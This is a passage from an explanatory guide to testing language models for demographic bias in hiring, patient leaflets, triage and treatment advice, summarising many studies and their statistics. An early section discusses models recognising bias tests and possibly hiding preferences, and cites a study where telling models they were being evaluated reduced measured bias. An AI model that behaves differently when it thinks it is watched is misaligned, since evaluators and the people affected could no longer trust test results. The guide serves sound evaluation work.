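Even a careful test can accidentally compare different cases. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a smaller set of hiring requests, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower under one wording. But a fault in the schedule had paired the Black names with weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference due to the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. They published the mistake. Other testers can catch similar ones by checking that every group's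 applications have the same average score in the main test.

### When a model recognises the test

When only the applicants' names differed, the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually recognised a bias test and ranked everyone equally. They also gave equal ranks, and were just as likely to describe the request as a fairness test, when the applicants were all of the same race and gender and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The equal ranks in the name test could mean that the models hid a preference once they recognised the test. But the otherwise identical text may be what led them to recognise it, and it is also a good reason to rank the applicants equally, so this kind of test cannot show whether a model has a preference.

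The way researchers ask models whether they recognize a bias test also affects the answer. When researchers offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five possible purposes, the models chose it for 70% of the lists that disguised the racial comparison and 74% of the lists that contained no such comparison. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they named bias testing for only 2% and 5% of those lists, respectively, so the multiple-choice question mostly measured how attractive that option was.

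There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a sentence to prompts telling models that they were taking part in an evaluation, which greatly reduced the measured bias in most of them. That study was about how a model's own values influence its answers, so demographic bias may respond differently.

Realistic detail may also reveal biases that don't appear with a bare prompt. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) describes a 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The disguised lists in Vohra and Ravikiran's study are some evidence against a large hidden bias, since the models rarely recognised them as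 tests and still showed no significant effect of race. But those prompts were short, and the models could answer only with numbers.

### How long a result lasts

Companies can change a model without changing its name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test three times over 13 months. Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities each time. But the one model still available under its original name had a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, and its preference for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. Testers therefore need to record the date, exact model and settings with any noise floor or null result, and measure both again when the provider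 replaces the model.

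## Checking written answers for stereotypes

A tester can compare two triage ratings directly, but two leaflets or case histories are harder to compare. When a model writes a leaflet or case history, it may have to choose a name, a sex, a job, a cause for the illness and a tone, and any of these can follow a stereotype even if the recommended treatment stays the same. It could suggest the same diet for two overweight children but blame one child's weight on the parents and the other's on genes.

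Stereotyped text can also do harm in teaching. Medical students who meet sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, only in cases about Black women may be slow to consider it in a White man. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that drafts messages to patients in systematically different language for different groups. A review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplified radiology reports to different reading levels depending on the racial context.

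Doctors can mistake an invented detail in a medical record for a fact. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* found that GPT-3.5 showed bias when rephrasing patient information in 16 of 200 reports. In one case the model invented a safari trip in South Africa for Black men, which a later doctor might take as a reason to test for malaria.

### Comparing invented patients with real ones

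One way to find such patterns is to have the model invent many patients with the same disease, count how many belong to each group, and compare the result with real patients:

misrepresentation = group's share of invented patients − group's share of real patients

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 describe patients with 18 conditions, running ten prompts 100 times each for every condition. Of its 1,000 sarcoidosis patients, 966 were Black, including 810 Black women. Where it specified gender, women made up 97% of its patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis. All three diseases are more common in these groups, but GPT-4 exaggerated the differences. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women at similar rates, it described men much more often. It generally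 underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except for hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

None of these cases is necessarily wrong on its own. If 70% of people with a disease are women, a woman is the best guess for any one patient, but a model that makes that guess every time will never write about a man.

Newer models that reason before answering did no better. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generating 36,000 cases set in the United States. It counted a gap of more than 20 percentage points as significant misrepresentation.

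| | GPT-4 (earlier study) | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median misrepresentation of Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |
| Conditions with a gap above 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a gap above 20 points for gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Both newer models overrepresented Black patients in cases of sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia and high blood pressure. They also underrepresented women, by a median of 27 points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1. The results show that reasoning does not remove the problem. It is unclear whether reasoning makes the problem worse, because the three models also differ in size and training. Testing one model with reasoning on and off would isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI and DeepSeek released the two newer models in early 2025, so current models may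 behave differently.

Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases. The model often noted that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without giving any figures, before choosing the patient. This suggests how the exaggeration could arise. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black people, who make up 13% of the population. Black patients are then only about 31% of all patients with the disease:

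(0.13 × 3) / (0.13 × 3 + 0.87) = 0.31

A model that always goes from "more common in Black people" to a Black patient will overstate their share by 69 points.

The direction of the error can differ between models. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three Chinese models and compared the patients in the models' answers with national surveys.

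| Patients | Real share in China | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority, high blood pressure | 10.3% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Ethnic minority, hepatitis B | 11.6% | 27.0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Low education, diabetes | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
| High education, hepatitis B | 22.2% | 92.4% | 38.4% | 85.2% |

The overall conclusion that the models overrepresent educated patients does not hold for Ernie's diabetes cases, which underrepresent them. A tester should therefore report results for each model and disease separately.

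### Problems with prevalence data

The comparison is only as accurate as the figures for real patients. Liu and colleagues chose three diseases with good national data but had no figures for the income or insurance of people with hepatitis B. Zack and colleagues took their US figures from separate publications on each disease. Figures based on diagnoses can also understate illness in groups with poor access to care, as the spending data behind the care-management algorithm did.

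Docking and colleagues found statistically significant racial differences for all 18 conditions, but with 1,000 invented patients per condition, even a harmless difference can be significant. Their 20-point threshold is more informative, and they report that the findings held with thresholds of 10 and 30.

Matching real prevalence is not always the right goal either. A teacher may want example cases of lupus to include more men than a clinic would see, so that students learn to recognise it in men. But telling a model to be fair may not produce a sensible mix of patients. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease. Telling it to consider prevalence made little difference.

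Stereotyped cases also can't be used to predict which patients will get worse advice. In a separate experiment, Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 19 written cases, changing only the patient's race or gender. In seven cases, these changes significantly affected the rank of the correct diagnosis. For a teenager with a sore throat, GPT-4 put glandular fever first for every White patient but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men, and otherwise suggested gonorrhoea. But no group did worse across all the cases, and GPT-4 did not favour the correct diagnosis more often in groups where the disease was more common. Its judgments of character did not always follow familiar prejudices either, as it was more likely to judge that White men were exaggerating their pain than that Black or Hispanic patients were.

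### Guessing a patient's sex from a job

A model can also fill in a detail that the record omits. In the French study of social histories described earlier, where models guessed a patient's sex from notes without grammatical clues, Ngo and colleagues measured the link between each circumstance and each guess with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of guessing "male" for manual workers / odds of guessing "male" for other patients

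If the odds ratio is 4, a model that guesses "male" for half of the other patients will do so for 80% of manual workers. In most of the models, the ratio for manual workers was between 1.4 and 17.6. Retirement, smoking and drinking also made "male" guesses more likely in several models, while being a student made "female" guesses more likely.

These guesses may often be right, since most manual workers are men. The researchers scored bias as distance from "uncertain", not from the patient's recorded sex, so a correct guess counted against the model as much as a wrong one. That is reasonable if the model should not guess at all, but the researchers' prompt called for a guess. A more realistic test would ask for a summary of the same notes and count how often the model wrote "he" or "she" without basis in the record.

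### Coding explanations

A tester can check who or what gets blamed for an illness in a model's answers by asking why the illness arose and sorting the causes in each answer into categories. A clinic might ask a model 100 times why a ten-year-old from a low-income family has become obese, and 100 times about a child from a high-income family. Two people then mark whether each answer mentions the parents' choices, biology or outside conditions such as food prices. If 70 answers about the poorer child mention the parents' choices but only 40 about the richer child do, the explanations differ by family income even if the advice is identical.

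In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a related method on seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Thinking. They asked about the risk of obesity rather than its cause. Some prompts described a child without mentioning any group. Two physicians found no stigmatising language in the 126 answers, but few answers mentioned social conditions such as access to food or housing. Qwen's answers did so most often, at 39%, and GLM's never did.

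Other prompts described two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race or family income, and asked which had the higher risk, "all other conditions" being equal. When both children had the same added risk factor, such as too little sleep, the models chose the low-income child as the one at higher risk in 40 of 42 decisions. Six of the seven models chose the Black child over the White child in at least four of six topics, while ChatGPT rated the Black and White children equally every time. When both children had two obese parents, every model except ChatGPT chose the Black, Asian or Hispanic child over the White child.

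The first set of prompts never mentioned race, so they gave the models little opportunity to stereotype racial groups. The polite language in the answers is therefore weak evidence that the models don't stereotype by race.

The comparisons also have a weakness, because asking "which child" encourages a model to rely on population statistics, and obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States. Those statistics are still a poor basis for comparing two children who are otherwise the same. The question makes less sense for income, because low income raises the risk of obesity through food, housing and other conditions that are equal in the prompt.

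Coding also depends on the coders. Researchers usually check their agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two physicians agreed on the medical accuracy of 95.2% of the answers. They would have agreed on 60.5% by chance, so kappa was 0.88, which is very high. They also passed every answer for stigmatising language. This made chance agreement 100%, so kappa could not be calculated, and their perfect agreement does not show that they would have recognised a subtle stereotype. Mixing in some answers with known stereotypes would test that. Testers should also compare the length of the answers, since longer answers usually mention more causes.

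### Grading open answers

People can grade a few hundred answers, but large tests often use another model as the grader. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 1,505 photographs of faces. Each model answered 38 multiple-choice questions and 31 open ones about hiring, law and health. A face alone cannot show whether someone is in pain or a security threat, so the correct choice for many questions was "Cannot tell". A grading model then checked the open answers for bias based on appearance.

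| Model | Correct choices, law | Correct choices, health | Open answers flagged, law | Open answers flagged, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% | 77.7% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Ovis2.5 | 84.3% | 98.5% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3 | 79.3% | 86.7% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 7.0% | 4.4% | 13.7% | 7.1% |

On multiple-choice health questions, Ovis2.5 almost always chose the correct answer and Llama-3.2-Vision almost never did, yet the grader flagged about the same share of their open-ended answers. A hospital that saw only the multiple-choice results would learn little about what either model writes.

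The flagged shares are less certain than they look. Several of the open questions ask the model to explain other people's prejudices, such as why someone might mistakenly find the person threatening. An honest answer has to describe a stereotype, and the grading model may flag that description as bias. Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge their reliance on a grading model as a limitation and report no confidence intervals.

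Grading models can also invent flaws, misdescribe an answer and miss factual errors in summaries, according to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026). A grader from the same family as the model it grades may share its blind spots. When a grader compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no effect of order in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time.

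Even a fairly good grader can give a misleading total. Suppose 50 of 1,000 leaflets contain a stereotype, and the grader catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 40 stereotyped leaflets and about 48 harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 8.8% when the true rate is 5%. If the tester knows both error rates, the total can be corrected:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

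The grader's error rates may also differ between groups. If it wrongly flags 15% of harmless leaflets about Black patients because they mention race, it will report a rate of about 18% for leaflets about Black patients, even if the true rate is still 5%. To measure these errors, people need to grade a sample from each group without seeing the grader's verdicts. They may disagree, as annotators did when looking for stereotypes in African American English texts, so they need written definitions and examples before they start.

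### What general benchmarks can predict

Developers often report results from general tests of stereotyping instead. StereoSet has a model fill a gap in a sentence such as "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys", choosing from "soft", "determined" and "fish". The meaningless last option is there to check whether the model understands the sentence. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, asks questions about short scenes. Some scenes lack the information needed to answer, so a model that names a person instead of saying it cannot tell may be relying on a stereotype. Both tests are quick to score and easy to repeat, but few people ask a medical or legal chatbot such questions.

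Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, examined whether a short test of this kind predicts bias in longer writing. They did not use StereoSet or BBQ, whose formats are hard to lengthen. Their short test measured the probability that a model would continue a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word, for 40 occupations. The longer tasks were bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English, all about the same occupations. The researchers scored each task in three ways, averaging over the occupations:

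neutrality = average of |p(male) − p(female)|

skew = average of p(male) − p(female)

stereotype = average of p(stereotypical gender) − p(other gender)

If a model made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, the two could cancel out and give a skew of zero, but the model would get the worst possible score for neutrality.

The models' ranking on the short test barely predicted their ranking on the longer tasks. The nine rank correlations averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. The longer tasks barely predicted one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so results from a realistic test of one use may not apply to another.

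This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only seven models, all versions of Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM, took both kinds of test. With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. It also covered only gender and occupation. Lum and colleagues justifiably conclude that nobody has yet shown short benchmarks to be reliable stand-ins for real use. Another reason for caution is that widely used methods rank the same models differently, as Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*

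Ngo and colleagues reply that artificial tests can still be useful if they draw on real patient records, as theirs did. Real records make a test more relevant to a hospital, but Ngo and colleagues did not check whether the models with the strongest stereotypes also wrote the worst summaries or advice. A hospital choosing a model to write leaflets should have each candidate write leaflets for the hospital's own patients and grade the results.

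## Testing medical triage and treatment advice

A triage rating is easier to grade than a leaflet because it can only be right, too urgent or not urgent enough. Deciding the correct rating for each patient is hard, and so is finding out whether the model's mistakes affect some patients more than others.

### Choosing the cases

Testers can take cases from real records or write their own. Real records contain the gaps and abbreviations that a model will have to handle in use, but the urgency rating in each record is only one nurse's judgment at the time. Young and Matthews cite an earlier study in which Black patients received less urgent ratings and waited longer than White patients with matching cases. A model that reproduced such ratings perfectly would reproduce the disparity. Clinicians can agree in advance on the right answers for cases written for the test, but these cases are usually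 tidier than real notes.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, gave GPT-4o the same basic instructions for three sets of cases.

| Cases | Source of the reference rating | Overtriaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI handbook | The handbook itself | 4.5% | 16.9% |
| Korean hospital records | Experts who reviewed the cases later | 35.2% | 12.8% |
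| American hospital records | The nurse on duty | 11.4% | 31.8% |

The model rated a little over half of the patients correctly in both sets of hospital records, but most of its errors overstated urgency in one set and understated it in the other. Some of that difference may come from the reference ratings or from triage rules, which vary between hospitals. A hospital should therefore test a model on its own records and have clinicians rate the cases again without seeing the original ratings.

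Written cases can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Aljohani and colleagues used 245 handbook cases as well as the 352 real records in their audit of children's triage. When they added a line about race or language, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B kept its original rating for 74% of the handbook cases but only 47% of the real records.

A test also needs some changes that should alter the answer, because a model that put every patient at level 3 would pass any counterfactual test that changed only social details. Aljohani and colleagues added findings such as "actively seizing on arrival" to the same records. Qwen2.5-7B then gave a more urgent rating to 86% of the children, and a version the researchers had fine-tuned on triage cases did so for all of them. The researchers report this check for only those two models. Another model in the audit, MedLLaMA2-7B, rarely changed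 its ratings when social details changed, but it may be just as unresponsive to a seizure.

### Why undertriage and overtriage need separate counts

Suppose a model misjudges the urgency of 15 of every 100 patients in each of two groups. In the first group it undertriages 12 and overtriages 3, and in the second it does the reverse. The error rates are equal, but patients in the first group are four times as likely to wait too long. Overtriage also does harm, since it takes staff away from sicker patients and can lead to unnecessary tests or psychiatric assessments, but a hospital would not consider the two errors equally serious.

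An average can also hide how often a model changes its ratings. Across all the kinds of detail that Aljohani and colleagues added, GPT-OSS-120B changed its rating 41% of the time, but about half of the changes went in each direction, so the average change was less than a hundredth of a level.

### Ten open models on children's triage

The audit of children's triage covered 18 details, including race, insurance, time of arrival and crowding in the department. The researchers first ran each model five times on identical prompts and dropped one, MedGemma-4B-PT, because it gave the same rating in all five runs for under 4% of the cases. For the other nine, the table shows how often an added line changed the rating of the real cases. "Social circumstances" covers insurance, income, neighbourhood and housing.

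| Model | Race or language: less urgent | Race or language: more urgent | Race or language: moved more than one level | Social circumstances: less urgent | Social circumstances: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained further on triage | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 0.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 7.7% | 4.9% | 0% | 16.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 1.5% | 11.5% | 5.3% |
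| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 6.8% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 31.3% | 9.1% | 29.7% | 37.3% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 31.5% | 19.7% | 26.3% | 30.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9% | 36.8% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 31.6% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 27.4% | 44.3% | 54.9% | 48.2% | 22.5% |

Neither size nor medical training made a model reliable. Both 27-billion-parameter MedGemma models, which Google adapted for medicine, did far worse than the general-purpose Qwen models.

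These figures average over every line the researchers added, including "White", "English" and "commercially insured", and compare each answer with the answer given without any added line, so they do not measure prejudice against any group. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT changed its ratings of more than half of the children by at least two levels. It gave identical ratings when the prompt stayed the same, so randomness cannot explain the changes. It was probably reacting more to the presence of an extra line than to its content. A tester can check for this by adding a clearly irrelevant line, such as the name of the family's pharmacy.

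Comparing two added lines measures bias better. The next table makes this comparison for Qwen2.5-7B, using Aljohani and colleagues' published detailed results. Each figure is the share of children rated more urgent minus the share rated less urgent, in percentage points.

| First line → second line | First line | Second line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White → Black | −1.7 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| No substance use → active substance use disorder | −8.5 | −13.4 | −4.8 |
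| Commercial insurance → no insurance | −17.1 | −9.4 | +7.7 |
| English → needs an interpreter | −9.4 | +8.2 | +17.6 |
| No psychiatric history → diagnosis and hospital stay | −7.7 | +12.5 | +20.2 |
| Stable housing → homelessness | −17.6 | +13.1 | +30.7 |

The difference between Black and White children is one child out of 352, compared with 108 for housing. Reassuring details, such as insurance or a stable home, lowered the urgency this model assigned, and most signs of hardship raised it. But a child with a substance use disorder was more likely to lose urgency than one without, though a net difference of 17 children is modest evidence from one small model.

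### Details that can matter clinically

Some of these changes may be defensible. Aljohani and colleagues accept that an ambulance crew's advance warning, a recent hospital stay or worries about safety at home may be relevant to the rating. But they hold that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not affect it unless they change how ill the patient is or how much the nurse can find out.

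| Detail | When it could change the urgency | When it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance called ahead | The crew saw danger signs | The patient simply had no car |
| Recent hospital stay | Fever a week after an operation | A sprain a week after an unrelated stay |
| Fear of harm at home | An injury that someone may have inflicted | A sore throat with no sign of harm |
| Needs an interpreter | The nurse cannot yet get a reliable history | An interpreter has taken a full history |
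| Psychiatric history | The patient may be suicidal | A broken wrist |
| Substance use | Possible overdose or withdrawal | An unrelated infection with the same vital signs |
| Homelessness | Possible hypothermia | The same illness at the same temperature |
| Race or insurance | No reason in ordinary triage | Any case |

Qwen2.5-7B gave 33% of the children a more urgent rating when the record mentioned concerns about safety at home. The prompt had told the model to ignore that detail, but some paediatricians would prefer the more urgent rating. When a test combines such details with plainly irrelevant ones, its total is hard to interpret. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) mixes the two kinds in its pairs of favourable and unfavourable details. The unfavourable ones include discharge from hospital within the past two weeks and a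 long delay in reaching the emergency department, both of which a nurse would want to know about.

Homelessness can also matter to treatment without affecting urgency. A doctor may keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to rest or store medicines. The tester therefore has to decide separately for each question the model answers which patient details are relevant.

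### Income, housing and LGBTQIA+ status

The largest study of this kind appeared in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments much more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even without a clinical need.

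Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People*, an article on an advocacy site, quotes the researchers as writing that models recommended mental health interventions for LGBTQIA+ people "approximately six to seven times more often than clinically indicated". The comparison is with what clinicians thought necessary, but a later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026), describes it as a comparison with other groups of patients.

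The ratio of a model's recommendation rate to the clinicians' rate can be much larger than the ratio between its rates for two groups of patients. Suppose clinicians think 5% of patients need a mental health assessment, and a model recommends one for 32% of gay patients and 28% of straight patients. The model's rate for gay patients is more than six times the clinicians' rate, but only 1.14 times its rate for straight patients. Most of the excess would then come from recommending too many assessments for both groups, and a smaller part would be bias. A test report should give both ratios.

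A retest later in 2025 suggests that the problem persisted in a newer model. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with the same kinds of label and found no improvement on GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. GPT-5 also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent while recommending fewer advanced tests for them. A single score for the level of care would have blended these two effects.

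Two follow-up studies from overlapping teams then found opposite patterns in mental health referrals. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-o1 write 100 cases of patients with digestive complaints, which two senior specialists checked. Each case had 34 versions, one without a label and 33 with one, and ten models answered four questions about each version, giving 136,000 answers. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for homeless, low-income, unemployed and some transgender patients than for patients without a label. For Black homeless patients, the odds ratio was 1.63 (95% interval 1.33 to 1.99). At that ratio, a model that referred 20% of unlabelled patients would refer about 29% of Black homeless patients.

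*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 invented emergency patients with dizziness, each again described in 34 versions. The models' rate of referral for mental health care was 7.7 percentage points lower for homeless patients than for unlabelled patients, and 12.2 points lower for Black transgender women. The models recommended brain scans slightly more often for low-income patients, whereas the 2025 emergency study had found less testing for this group.

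A simple stereotype that homeless people are mentally ill cannot explain both results. The studies tested different models on different complaints. A model that attributes a stomach ache to stress in one patient might attribute dizziness to drink, drugs or dehydration in the same patient, which would lower the chance of a psychiatric referral. This is a guess, but a tester can investigate it by asking the model for the suspected cause as well as the referral. A hospital can't assume that a bias found in one specialty will have the same direction in another.

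Tessler and colleagues asked each question ten times to average out much of the random variation, while Levartovsky and colleagues asked each question once. Each of Levartovsky and colleagues' comparisons drew on ten models and 100 cases, so random variation is unlikely to have produced their main results, but they could not measure how often a particular model would change its answer when asked again.

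### Notes that doubt or blame the patient

In these tests, a tester adds each label as a sentence, but real records also contain the opinions of whoever wrote them. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested the effect of stigmatising language, which is wording that doubts, blames or disparages the patient without adding clinical facts. They wrote one neutral case for each of four conditions (sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia) and replaced up to 21 phrases or sentences with stigmatising versions. For example, a man who "still has 10/10 pain" becomes one who "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10.

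Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose among four treatments for each patient. For the man with sickle cell disease, the choices ranged from an anti-inflammatory injection to a high dose of a strong opioid. The researchers gave 0 points for the least intensive choice, 50 for either middle choice and 100 for the most intensive. They compared the average score for each stigmatising version with the score for the neutral one.

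Stigmatising language lowered the treatment scores of all nine models, though some models' scores held steady in some conditions. One sentence of it lowered scores by a statistically significant amount, and scores kept falling as the number of sentences rose to seven. Language expressing doubt lowered scores most. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, perhaps because no laboratory test confirms it and the model has little besides the patient's account to rely on. Changing the patient's name, age, sex or race had much smaller effects.

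The models also filled in a questionnaire that researchers use to measure doctors' attitudes to a patient, with questions about respect and whether the patient exaggerates. Those scores fell in every model and condition. This matters when models write summaries and letters, because the text could imply that the patient exaggerates even if the treatment stays the same.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition, and neither helped much. Having the model reason at length before deciding reduced the effect without removing it, and helped less the more stigmatising sentences the note contained. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well than reasoning. The models apparently failed to remove all the wording that influenced them.

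One weakness of the design is that the 128 versions, which vary by name, age, sex and race, are based on only four patients. The scale also treats more intensive treatment as better, so an unnecessary scan counts as a gain. Some replacements also change the facts a doctor could learn from the note. In the neutral note, the man with sickle cell disease has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them, while in the stigmatising one he is "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor. The phrase about insisting is a fairer test, because the pain score is the same in both notes.

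Even with these reservations, the study shows a gap in tests that swap racial labels. If clinicians express doubt more often in their notes about Black patients, a tester who changes "Black" to "White" in a real record leaves that wording in both versions. The model will treat the two versions alike and pass, while Black patients continue to get less treatment because of the doubts in their notes. To detect this, a tester has to change the wording as well as the label.

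### ChatGPT Health and the reassuring relative

Most of these studies tested models through developer interfaces, but in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a product that people were already using. They wrote 60 cases in 21 clinical areas, and three physicians set the right level of urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The four levels, listed in *Supplementary Data SD1 Clinical Guidelines Evidence*, ranged from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department. The 16 versions of each case, which produced 960 answers in total, varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to care such as lack of insurance or transport, and whether a relative or friend played down the symptoms.

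ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, according to Mount Sinai, its explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting. It also rated only 35% of the patients who needed no urgent care correctly, so making it more cautious would worsen its errors on these patients.

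When a relative or friend played down the symptoms, the recommendation in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. If 5% of those recommendations would have changed anyway, this ratio would raise the figure to 38%, with an interval from 16% to 66%. The effect is large, but its exact size is very uncertain. Such comments have an effect like that of the doubtful phrases in the stigmatising notes, since both add someone else's opinion that the symptoms are not serious. Patients whose families habitually dismiss their pain would be at particular risk.

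Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care, but they state that their confidence intervals did not rule out clinically important differences. Such intervals can be wide. For example, each case had 16 versions, so four emergency cases would provide only 64 answers. If half were about Black patients and half about White patients, and the product caught half of the emergencies in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 25 percentage points. Comparing versions of the same case can narrow that interval, but four cases can't represent emergencies in general. The study therefore falls well short of showing that the product has no racial bias.

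### Why the results on race disagree

Omar and colleagues found that models treated Black patients differently in emergency cases. Young and Matthews found no such difference in their pain audit, and Qwen2.5-7B treated Black and White children almost the same. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. The gastroenterology and dizziness studies compared each identity label with no label, which mixes the effect of that identity with the effect of mentioning any identity.

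*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude changed its diagnosis in 12% to 15.5% of assessments, depending on the race in the prompt. The rate of change did not differ statistically significantly between races for diagnosis, treatment or referral in any of the three models tested. But equal rates of change are weak evidence of equal treatment, because one group's diagnoses could become more serious while another's became less so.

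The age of the models also matters. Lee and colleagues tested seven models, mostly from 2024, on real adult emergency records in which they changed only sex and race. Five models' ratings differed significantly by race, while those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini did not. In the most extreme result, GPT-4o-mini rated White men about two-thirds of a level less urgent than Native Hawaiian women, with average levels of 3.05 and 2.38. The reported averages put White men last, or tied for last, in only three of the seven models, although the researchers write that White men were consistently the lowest priority across all of them. It is safer to conclude that several older models responded to race in ways that differed from model to model. Young and Matthews' gender audit of triage also found that bias varied between models.

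A third reason is case difficulty, since a social detail has little room to change an obvious answer. Tessler and colleagues found that differences shrank when the dizziness cases contained clearer diagnostic information, and that the reassuring relative had the most effect in borderline cases. In the pain audit, by contrast, many models offered almost every patient an opioid. A test that uses only textbook emergencies will probably find little bias, so it should also include patients on the boundary between two triage levels, where experienced nurses disagree.

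### Checking changes against what happened to patients

Aljohani and colleagues measured how often ratings changed, not how often a change would have hurt someone. Past records can help testers estimate harm because they show what happened to the patients. A tester could take patients who needed intensive care or emergency surgery within a day and count how often a mention of homelessness or a psychiatric diagnosis moved them to a less urgent level. Among patients who went home safely without treatment, the tester would count moves to a more urgent level. A change that corrected a bad first rating would then count in the model's favour.

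This method could change whether a detail's effect is judged harmful. In the children's audit, mentioning homelessness mostly raised the urgency rating, which would be protective if the original ratings were too low but wasteful if they were right. Mentioning substance use lowered the rating, and even a small drop would be serious if it affected the sickest children.

Outcomes are not a perfect reference either. A patient whom a nurse correctly rated as urgent may have avoided intensive care because treatment came early, and would then look like someone who was never urgent. Doctors' decisions also shape the record, as in the estimate that hospitals admitted Asian patients only at a higher risk of death than other patients, so admission alone is a poor measure of need. Testers should combine several outcomes, including deaths and return visits after discharge, and ask clinicians to review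 cases where the outcome and the original rating do not match.

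## Testing legal advice and court decisions

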